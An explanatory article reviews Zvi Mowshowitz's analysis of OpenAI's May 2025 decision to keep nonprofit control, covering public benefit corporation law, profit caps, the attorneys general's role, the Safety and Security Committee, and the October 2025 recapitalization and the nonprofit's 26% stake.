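# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI's May 2025 claim that its nonprofit would keep control

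## OpenAI's structure and the plan it dropped in May 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz published *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control* in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, on 7 May 2025. Two days earlier, OpenAI had dropped a plan to free its business from the charity that controls it. Mowshowitz found the replacement plan "not ideal but ultimately acceptable" in principle, but asked how much control the charity would have in practice, whether it would get a fair price for what it was giving up, and what it would do with the money.

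### A charity that managed a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, OpenAI, Inc. ("the nonprofit"). Its charitable purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave $137 million in cash. According to OpenAI (2024) in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the laboratory estimated by 2019 that it would need about $10 billion, far more than donations could supply.

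So the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, at first a limited partnership and later a limited liability company (LLC). The nonprofit owned part of the subsidiary and also managed it through OpenAI GP LLC, a second entity that it wholly owned. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the later restructuring, described this structure in a letter of May 2025. Tong (2025) reported in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* that the nonprofit, as sole manager, had day-to-day control of the business, including the power to fire executives.

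OpenAI warned investors at the start of their paperwork that its mission came before their returns, in a notice reproduced in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the announcement of the new company. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that the board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned five days later after employees protested.

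The other half of the structure was the profit cap, which limited what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above that belonged to the nonprofit.

The 100x cap was never the general rule, though people often took it for one. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* points out that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. Altman said in 2021 that the figure was by then in single digits. The same post cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Compounded, that would double a cap in about four years, so the longer OpenAI took to pay investors back, the less the cap would have limited their returns.

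The nonprofit's financial interest consisted of a capped stake of its own and the whole residual above everyone else's caps. It received the capped stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it moved into the company, at an independently assessed value, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, based on reporting from 2023. The residual might be worth nothing if OpenAI became merely a successful software company, but it would be most of the money if OpenAI built AGI and earned the sums its founders talked about. In 2019 OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. OpenAI has never disclosed the caps in full, so nobody outside the company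 can firmly value the nonprofit's interest.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Both the plan that OpenAI dropped and the one that replaced it would turn the LLC into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named public benefit, but it does not rank them.

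A charity's directors do not balance interests in this way. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. They may consider investors' wishes where that helps the charitable purpose, but never at its expense. Suppose OpenAI would earn billions by releasing a new model now, but its safety staff want three more months of testing. A charity's directors may consider only which choice serves the mission, while an ordinary PBC's directors must also consider the money.

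The PBC form is weakest on enforcement. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing duty. For a company on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $300 billion valuation OpenAI reported in May 2025, 2% came to $6 billion. Directors owe the public no duty on account of the public benefit. They satisfy their duty to the shareholders and the company if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A PBC must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public purpose since Delaware passed the law more than a decade earlier.

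Critics of the restructuring feared that investors would use these suits to push OpenAI toward profit. The statute only modestly supports that fear, because its lenient standard protects a board that gives up revenue for the mission as well as one that does the reverse, and a nonprofit with a large shareholding could also sue. The PBC form would leave directors free to favor the mission in most decisions, but it would no longer let anyone acting for the public compel them to.

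OpenAI's leaders had once recognized the difference. In 2019, when asked why the new company was not a PBC, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they needed to "custom-write" rules establishing a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up all three. The LLC would become a PBC with ordinary stock and the mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history. Press reports in January 2025 put the intended stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private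 Gain calculates as between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations is used.

OpenAI said it planned the change because it needed to raise more money. It wrote that investors wanted to back it but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Its lawyers later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure. They contrasted this with rivals' spending, up to $65 billion that year at Meta and $75 billion at Google. According to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), a round led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, required OpenAI to restructure by the end of 2025, and an earlier round gave it two years.

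Another reason OpenAI gave was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", a restriction the structure had been designed to impose.

### The attorneys general and the open letter

In the United States, state attorneys general are responsible for objecting when a charity's directors give away too much, since a charity has no shareholders to do so. Two of them had authority over OpenAI: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its charitable assets. Either could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. They also had a stake in the outcome, because their authority over the business ran through the nonprofit and would in effect have ended if the nonprofit lost control of the company.

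In April 2025 a group of critics asked both to step in. More than 30 people signed the open letter *Not For Private Gain* (2025), including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Fortune reported. The signatories based their case on the wording of the nonprofit's mission, which is to make sure AGI goes well for humanity, whoever builds it. They argued that the nonprofit can best do this by controlling one of the few companies that might build AGI, and that no sum of money could buy the same influence elsewhere. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

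The signatories listed six safeguards at risk. The mission came before profit, and the attorneys general could enforce the directors' duty to it. Investors' returns were capped, most of the board had to be independent, and the nonprofit would own AGI once it was built. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and would start helping it. Altman had praised most of these safeguards himself. In his May 2023 *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, he credited OpenAI's "unusual structure" with keeping it focused on its long-term mission. The signatories wanted to know what had changed since then.

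Their most effective point was the narrower one that OpenAI had barely explained why the nonprofit had to give up control. In its own court filings, OpenAI complained that investors found the structure's profit caps unfamiliar, but that is a reason only to change the caps. It had said little about control except that it wanted to give investors' interests more weight. The nonprofit also wouldn't be compensated for losing control, because the shares on offer would only replace the economic interest it already had.

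OpenAI argued that if it could not raise capital on the same terms as its rivals, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first. The signatories replied that keeping OpenAI competitive helps only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead, and that its duty to the public was the main thing that set it apart. They also listed complaints about OpenAI's conduct, including hurried safety tests and a broken promise of computing power for safety research. The list is awkward for the signatories because everything on it happened while the nonprofit was in control. They addressed this in a footnote, arguing that when OpenAI fails to keep a commitment, the remedy is to enforce it.

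### The announcement of 5 May 2025

OpenAI gave way on control and kept the rest. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, OpenAI (2025) published a statement by the board's chair, Bret Taylor, with four promises:

- The nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI.
- The LLC would become a PBC, which has to consider both shareholders and the mission.
- The nonprofit would control the PBC and also be a large shareholder in it.
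- The mission would stay the same, and the PBC would share it.

Taylor said the board had decided this after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general.

OpenAI still dropped the profit cap. In a letter to employees that OpenAI published with the statement, Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". On this view, a cap matters a great deal if one company may end up with much of the world's wealth, but much less if competition lowers profits. Everyone would now hold normal stock, which Altman called "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

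Investors seemed willing to accept the new plan. Altman told reporters that he still expected SoftBank's money and that the plan was "well over the bar" for raising funds (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). This supports the open letter's narrow point, because if OpenAI could raise the money with the nonprofit still in charge, the obstacle had been the profit cap rather than the nonprofit's control.

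The announcement left out the size of the nonprofit's stake. Altman wrote only that independent financial advisers would support the amount, and Taylor declined to give a figure when reporters asked. (It came to 26% in the end, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records.)

It also left "control" undefined. Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the same people as the nonprofit's board. Controlling shareholders choose directors, but this is much less than managing the company. The Delaware Supreme Court has observed that a majority of the votes does not by itself put a shareholder "in a position of active control".

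Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers specified that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, the power to remove them at any time for any reason, and the right to consent to major decisions such as a sale of the company or a change to its mission. They did not list the power to fire executives or hold back a model. Jennings said she would review whether the nonprofit "retains appropriate control" but did not say what would count as appropriate.

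## What Mowshowitz argued, and the replies

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had made a real concession but had not yet specified its terms. He thought that by mentioning the attorneys general, the board had in effect admitted that its earlier plan was illegal, though he allowed that the directors might simply have examined the plan properly and changed their minds.

He had some sympathy for the move to ordinary stock. The existing structure did "important good things", he wrote, but it also put investors off, so OpenAI had to give away more of the company to people who wanted profit. He thought the change could be a reasonable trade for easier access to capital, provided OpenAI carried out the exchange fairly and did not use it to slip in further changes.

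### Three conditions

Mowshowitz would accept the deal only if the nonprofit:

- had "truly robust control" that let it guide AI development in practice
- received a share of the profits worth as much as its old interest
- spent the money on its original mission, rather than on generic philanthropy or marketing for OpenAI

The second condition rests on his claim that most of the present value of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit. Whether it did depends on how likely enormous success is. In an invented example, OpenAI has a 5% chance of earning $50 trillion, of which the caps let investors keep $2 trillion, and a 95% chance of earning $500 billion, all of which the caps let them keep. The nonprofit's share of expected profits is then about 80%. If the chance of enormous success is 0.5% instead, the share falls to about a third.

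Mowshowitz set the third condition because he worried about how OpenAI described the nonprofit's work. Altman's letter to employees promised much the same charitable programs as the December plan. Mowshowitz saw signs that the nonprofit would mostly buy AI services for other charities, which would return the money to OpenAI as revenue and do little for AGI safety. In that case, he thought the funds would be useless to the mission, although the nonprofit could still do good through its control of the company.

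### Why votes are weaker than management

Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit needs control so that it can affect important decisions as they happen. He wrote that voting shares alone would be a "massive downgrade" from the board's existing power, which "already wasn't so great". If OpenAI were about to release a dangerous model this week, the nonprofit could order it to stop as the company's manager, but as a shareholder it would have to persuade the PBC's directors, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time.

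The example is somewhat weaker if the same people sit on both boards, as Taylor said they probably would at first, because they could then stop the release themselves. But they would be acting as PBC directors, with the duties of that role.

Mowshowitz covered the legal side by quoting at length from a thread by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin suspected that "control" meant special voting shares, because the announcement resembled a proposal OpenAI had floated in February. If so, he argued, the nonprofit would lose its direct power to decide whether to deploy a model or license it to another company. The duty to put the mission first would be replaced by a duty to balance it against profit, and investors could sue if they thought the PBC was neglecting their returns. Wiblin asked who would pursue such cases harder, investors with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake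 or a nonprofit run by "9 very busy volunteers". He could not see what the nonprofit was getting in exchange.

Wiblin said he was reading the announcement cynically and might be wrong. Mowshowitz called the thread the "maximally skeptical and cynical take" and thought it a sensible place to start, given OpenAI's record. In his own, more guarded summary, he said the nonprofit's control would be weaker at best and possibly fake, and that the plan was an improvement, though perhaps a small one.

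Wiblin himself softened two of these points within a day, in the podcast episode *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* He said investor lawsuits were worth raising but "maybe not such a massive issue". He also said that owners seldom step in on particular business decisions and usually get their way by threatening to remove the chief executive, so the nonprofit might be losing a power it would never have used.

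His guest, Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law program at UCLA, thought that power was worth keeping. She suggested giving the nonprofit a contractual veto over decisions about how OpenAI develops advanced AI, however few shares it held. The nonprofit could leave ordinary products alone and intervene only when a major new system looked dangerous, which investors should be able to accept. She told Transformer, in *Who will 'control' OpenAI?*, that contracts should also limit investors' right to sue when the company does not maximize profit. Under her proposal, OpenAI could have met Mowshowitz's first condition, or come close, without giving up the PBC.

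### Do profit caps assume a single winner?

Altman had justified dropping the profit cap by pointing to competition among many AGI companies. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon made the same case more bluntly. Roon wrote that the cap came from a time when people expected AGI development to be "more singular than it actually is", and that people should by now be discussing when Nvidia will need a cap.

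Mowshowitz replied that a cap makes sense whenever a few companies each have real market power, even if no single company wins. If competition were nearly perfect and every company's models were interchangeable, profits would stay low and the cap would never take effect, so keeping it would do no real harm.

The journalist Garrison Lovely used the same logic to argue that investors would not push to remove a cap they never expected to reach. He made the argument in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, which he published in his newsletter, Obsolete, on the day of the announcement. He also doubted that the structure's complexity bothered investors more than the cap did.

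This is a good argument against Altman's explanation, but it does not show that investors expected OpenAI to dominate the world economy. Later investors had much lower caps than the first ones. Someone who invested at a $300 billion valuation, with returns capped at five times their investment, would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth about $1.5 trillion, ignoring dilution and any yearly increase in the cap. Several technology companies were already worth more than that. A cap that low could cost investors a lot of money even in the world Altman described, with many successful AI companies.

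One reader of Mowshowitz's post on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, disputed his premise. The reader thought the caps were useful only because they scared off investors, since a company short of money has to build products people will buy instead of heading straight for AGI. Mowshowitz's point about giving away less of the company works as a reply only if OpenAI would have raised similar sums with or without the caps.

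### Commercial pressure and a friendly board

Mowshowitz expected the terms to get worse over time. Commercial interests would keep asking for more control and profits, saying each time that it was necessary, and the nonprofit's defenders would be "playing defense, forever". He thought the power to intervene in real time was especially vulnerable because it is unusual. Investors and managers can always ask why OpenAI needs something that other companies do without, and a director who says no faces what he called "mild social awkwardness".

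He wrote that this ratchet "only goes one way". That is a little too strong, since OpenAI had just dropped a plan to take something from the nonprofit. But the nonprofit was still moving into a weaker position than it had under the 2019 structure.

He also doubted that the directors would resist. He described all nine as very friendly to Altman, but he expected them to have "real limits" because they were established professionals with reputations to protect. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the same people had been on course to approve the December plan, which Mowshowitz considered completely unacceptable. The objection is strong because, as far as the public record shows, the change between December and May came from outside pressure. The episode is therefore better evidence about the attorneys general than about the board. Another reader thought the formal terms hardly mattered, because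 Altman had held the real power since employees forced his return in 2023.

### Three reasons for hope

Mowshowitz was still hopeful in his conclusion. He thought public pressure had worked, whether by getting officials to enforce the law or by making OpenAI compromise. He also thought the nonprofit would be in a much better position than under the old plan, and that OpenAI would now find it harder to argue that it had to change its structure to raise money.

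His third reason was that the plan would protect OpenAI's leaders if they chose to act well. If Altman wanted to delay a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, shareholders at an ordinary company would press him hard to release it. Under the plan, he could expect the board to back him and the structure to shield him from investors and lawsuits. Lovely gives an example of why this protection is useful. After the board dismissed Altman in 2023, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told the director Helen Toner that her vote had violated her duties, and she could answer that her duty was to humanity.

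But the same structure does nothing to stop a chief executive who wants to release the model anyway. Mowshowitz said he did not expect the board to be a meaningful check on Altman "if Altman decides to act recklessly or greedily". He compared the plan with OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks from its models, the Preparedness Framework, which he considered valuable only if the people in charge followed its spirit.

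This reason for hope is hard to reconcile with the lawsuits Wiblin feared, because a PBC's leaders would have little protection if investors could easily sue it for putting safety before revenue. Delaware's lenient standard for directors favors Mowshowitz on this point.

Mowshowitz still gave OpenAI a failing grade, though he said that many of its competitors were doing far worse. A reader worried in the comments on his newsletter that a company which improves and still fails might decide it can never please its critics and stop trying. Another replied that such effects are very hard to predict and that writers should say what they believe, but agreed that improvement deserved a warmer response. The objection is fair about tone, but Mowshowitz did call the reversal a victory, and a higher grade would have required him to say that OpenAI was now safe enough, which he did not believe.

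### The coalition's letter of 12 May

The *Not For Private Gain* group sent the attorneys general a second letter a week after the announcement. Its five signatories included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on PBCs. They said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that by default it would still remove four of the six safeguards listed in their first letter. OpenAI had not said what would happen to the other two, which were the independent majority on the board and the promise to help a rival close to AGI.

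The signatories' best argument was that replacing directors cannot restore a duty that the company's founding documents leave out. If the PBC's board put profit ahead of the mission and the nonprofit fired it, the new directors would have the same duty to balance interests and might feel bound to make the same choice.

Their main request was that the PBC's certificate of incorporation put the mission above all other interests. They also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire executives as well as directors or, failing that, an outside body with authority comparable to the attorneys general's.

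Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who signed the letter, explained it in another 80,000 Hours episode, *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin*. He said the nonprofit had its "hand on the lever" at the time, but under the new plan would only choose whose hand was there. A lawsuit would be a poor substitute for that control because it might take years and would usually start after OpenAI had released the model. The attorneys general could act only through whatever powers the nonprofit kept.

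The podcast's introduction claims more than Whitmer's evidence supports. It calls OpenAI's concession "largely meaningless" in itself and states that, by default, PBC directors cannot legally put the public interest ahead of profit. The statute does not rank the two, and Whitmer himself described how much courts defer to directors. He was also less pessimistic than the introduction, because OpenAI could write stronger commitments into the PBC's certificate, which is public, whereas the LLC's operating agreement was secret. He was unsure how far Delaware law would let a certificate favor the mission, because courts have decided few cases on the question.

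### OpenAI's defense of 15 May

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers gave a fuller defense in a letter to California's attorney general answering a petition from a separate coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations.

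The lawyers started from the position in OpenAI's Charter that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect on how AGI changes society. Staying there had become vastly more expensive. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The lawyers argued that keeping up with the fundraising of rivals that had no charitable purpose was therefore part of serving the mission.

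They also defended the board. It had a majority of independent directors, had added five of them in the months after Altman's return, and had adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The nonprofit would swap its claim on capped profits for shares that gave it "more immediate access to capital". This argument has some force, because the nonprofit would be paid last under the old structure and, as Chan Loui noted, had not yet received any distributions.

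The lawyers' weak point is their claim that the plan was "not a sale or a conversion". They used it to dismiss Musk's February 2025 bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit as irrelevant, since they said control was not changing hands. But they also acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would still choose the directors, but they would no longer owe an undivided duty to the mission, and the lawyers offered the nonprofit nothing for that loss. Their comparison with Mozilla does not help much either, because the charitable Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser, so no outside shareholders compete with its mission.

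Lovely, who obtained the letter, asked Whitmer about the newly confirmed power to hire and fire directors. Whitmer welcomed it but called it "a far cry" from direct control. Lovely also reported that SoftBank's finance chief had told investors that from SoftBank's perspective "nothing has really changed". That could mean the nonprofit's control was empty, as critics might argue, or equally that SoftBank had cared mainly about the profit cap all along.

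### Which claims later events could test

Lovely made the most definite forecasts that month. He predicted that:

- the profit caps would disappear
- investors would not reclaim the $26.6 billion that they had reportedly given on condition that OpenAI restructure, because they would accept the new plan in return for uncapped profits
- the nonprofit would receive tens of billions of dollars in compensation
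- it would spend most of that on OpenAI services for nonprofits and governments, especially groups able to make trouble for the company

Altman's letter had come close to announcing the end of the caps, so the first prediction was fairly safe. The last prediction was the boldest, and was a specific version of Mowshowitz's fear about marketing.

Mowshowitz mostly set conditions, but events could test several of them. The PBC's certificate of incorporation would show whether the nonprofit had any power beyond its votes, in particular the power to stop a release. The nonprofit's grants would show whether it had become a customer for OpenAI's products. Any later change to the nonprofit's powers would bear on his claim that commercial pressure moves in one direction. Whether the nonprofit's stake is fair is harder to judge without knowing the full terms of the profit caps.

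His doubts about the board are even harder for outsiders to test. Directors who never publicly overrule Altman may be deferring to him or settling disagreements in private. He also hoped the structure would protect well-meaning leaders, but outsiders would see that protection mainly if OpenAI gave up revenue for safety and investors sued.

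## What the October 2025 restructuring gave the nonprofit

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The LLC became OpenAI Group PBC, investors and employees swapped their capped interests for ordinary stock, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general had agreed not to object, on conditions listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and, more briefly, in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

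In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz was "reasonably happy" with the nonprofit's new control rights but disgusted by how much money it had given up.

### Class N stock

The nonprofit holds all of the PBC's Class N stock, a special class of shares that carries the power to appoint the PBC's directors. It keeps control for as long as it holds these shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. Under the California memorandum, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to:

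- change its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock

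Without these rules, the PBC could make the nonprofit's shares worthless without changing them, for instance by selling an investor new shares with more votes. Mowshowitz, who noted that he is not a lawyer, thought the protections were about as robust as anyone could reasonably hope for.

But the list covers only changes to the structure. The PBC can set prices, sell advertising or lobby against a bill without asking the nonprofit. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could have decided all of these itself as the LLC's sole manager.

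The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. He cannot veto it, but he has three weeks to prepare a court case. Mowshowitz asked what would happen if Altman wanted the nonprofit to give up its Class N stock. A friendly board could agree, but this would almost certainly count as a change of control, so the nonprofit would have to notify the attorney general first.

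The memorandum also commits senior PBC staff to being available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Not For Private Gain thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. The attorneys general now have regular meetings and specific promises to enforce, where previously they had only a general power they could choose to use.

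### Safety and security decisions

The nonprofit kept more power over safety than over anything else. The PBC's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On these issues, the rule answers the best argument in the coalition's letter of 12 May, that firing directors would not help if their replacements had the same duty to balance the mission against profit.

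The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also overrule the PBC. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and a contract between the two organizations gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Suppose the safety staff want three more months to test a model and the PBC's directors want to launch it now. The SSC can order the delay without replacing anyone or going to court. This power is close to the contractual veto that Chan Loui suggested in May.

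According to the memorandum, the SSC already had this power, so the restructuring preserved it. The SSC's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he can observe all of the PBC's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

How much these rules cover depends on what counts as "safety and security", which OpenAI has not publicly defined. The memorandum includes everything the SSC does in its official role under that term, but that role is set out in an unpublished board resolution of September 2024. The contract is not public either, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), whose September review found that outsiders could not tell what approval rights the SSC has in practice.

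The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, warned that OpenAI might classify pricing, partnerships, release dates and the division of computing power as ordinary business. For example, if the safety team asks for a fifth of OpenAI's chips, the directors could treat the request as a safety decision, in which only the mission counts, or as a budget decision, in which investors' interests count too.

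The nonprofit's board could also narrow the SSC's authority later. It would have to notify the attorney general of any material change. Mowshowitz welcomed this requirement but found it worrying, because it implied that such changes might happen.

The SSC's members are part-time directors, so they need staff to use their powers well. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, Whitmer called on OpenAI to hire management for the committee. The memorandum makes this fairly easy, because it requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

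Outside safety, the results were mixed. The PBC adopted the OpenAI Charter, but Not For Private Gain points out that the Charter's promise to help a rival close to AGI would bind the PBC legally only if it were in the certificate. The nonprofit lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI builds. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, but it now runs through 2032 and includes models built after AGI.

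### Who can remove the directors and the chief executive

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* described the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. But when the deal closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so they were supervising themselves. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". The attorneys general required that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and that directors on both boards receive annual training on their duties to each organization.

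Not For Private Gain argued that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to replace them means almost nothing. That power would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Mowshowitz wrote that the terms gave the nonprofit "the sole power to appoint and remove directors", but only the power to appoint is exclusive. Not For Private Gain found in the PBC's certificate that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A clause in the California memorandum also suggests that shareholders have a vote on directors. It exempts some Class B stock from the rule about creating shares that can vote on directors, which would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no such vote.

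Shareholders would find this power hard to use. At closing, the nonprofit held 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the other 47%. If every share has one vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about 90% of the shares it does not own, and Microsoft alone could block the attempt. With seven directors on the PBC's board, shareholders could remove at most two a year, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Removing directors would become easier if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

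Bylaws adopted in October 2025 also require the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to a summary in an e-commerce newsletter, Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The rule became public only in May 2026. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Elon Musk's expert witness, described it in court papers. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion, but lost because the jury found that he had sued too late.

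Shopifreaks adds that Altman would need only two other directors on his side to survive. That is right if all seven PBC directors vote, including Altman, because dismissal would then take five votes. But Altman is an employee, and if only the other six vote, dismissal takes four votes, the same as a simple majority. The two-thirds rule would therefore have changed little on a board of that size. It would matter more on a larger board, such as one with eight non-employee directors, where dismissal would take six votes instead of five.

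It probably matters more that the PBC's board now decides whether to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 the nonprofit's board could dismiss Altman directly. Now, if the PBC's directors want to keep him, the nonprofit must first replace enough of them. Those directors must also consider shareholders' interests, unless the dispute is about safety. Mowshowitz had wanted the nonprofit to keep the power to appoint and fire the chief executive.

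### The 26% stake and the warrant

The nonprofit's 26% of the PBC was worth about $130 billion at OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Much of the increase from the $30 billion reported in January came from OpenAI's rising valuation, since the earlier stake of 9% to 19% of the company would have been worth roughly $45 billion to $95 billion by October.

An OpenAI employee defended the new structure by comparing it to those of Patagonia and Change.org, among others. Mowshowitz replied that a nonprofit owns 98% of Patagonia's shares and another owns all of Change.org. At OpenAI, outside investors and employees own almost three-quarters of the company that the nonprofit controls.

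The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the higher the price is then, the more shares the nonprofit gets. A tenfold rise would require growth of nearly 17% a year and, if OpenAI issued no new shares, would make the company worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares are involved, so outsiders cannot value the warrant. It somewhat resembles the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps, which was also worth most if OpenAI succeeded enormously, but that claim would have started paying at a much lower level of success.

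Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed and might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. It described the condition as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years. According to OpenAI, however, the payment depends on the share price at the end of that period, so the nonprofit would gain nothing extra by reaching that increase early. The warrant still gives the nonprofit a reason to want a very high share price, as its ordinary stock does.

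### Comparing the old claim with the new one

Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors take about $272 billion in total. Under the old terms, investors would take the first $272 billion that OpenAI paid its owners, and the nonprofit would take the rest. Under the new terms, the nonprofit takes 26% of everything OpenAI ever pays its owners. The nonprofit would receive the same amount either way if those payments totaled about $368 billion, and above that it would receive more under the old terms.

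| Total payouts (V) | Nonprofit under the old caps | Nonprofit with 26% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion | +$52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |

This calculation leaves out later investors, dilution and the warrant. Later investors matter a lot because they had their own caps, and Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was low even when Levine gave it. If the caps totaled $500 billion, the old terms would pay the nonprofit more than the new ones only once V passed about $676 billion.

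The value of the old claim also depends on how uncertain OpenAI's future is. If OpenAI were certain to pay out $500 billion, the 26% stake would be worth $130 billion and the old claim $228 billion. If OpenAI instead had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing, the stake would still be worth $130 billion on average, but the old claim would be worth $364 billion, because the nonprofit would receive $728 billion in the good outcome and nothing in the bad one.

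### How much the nonprofit lost

Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought there was a plausible case for over $500 billion, though he left the full calculation to others. At a $500 billion valuation, a $250 billion loss would mean the old claim had been worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. That is close to the even-odds example above, so it is possible, but only if Levine's estimate is about right and OpenAI's prospects are very uncertain. A $500 billion loss would make the old claim worth more than the whole company at that valuation, so it makes sense only at a much higher one, such as the $1 trillion that Mowshowitz considered possible if OpenAI went public.

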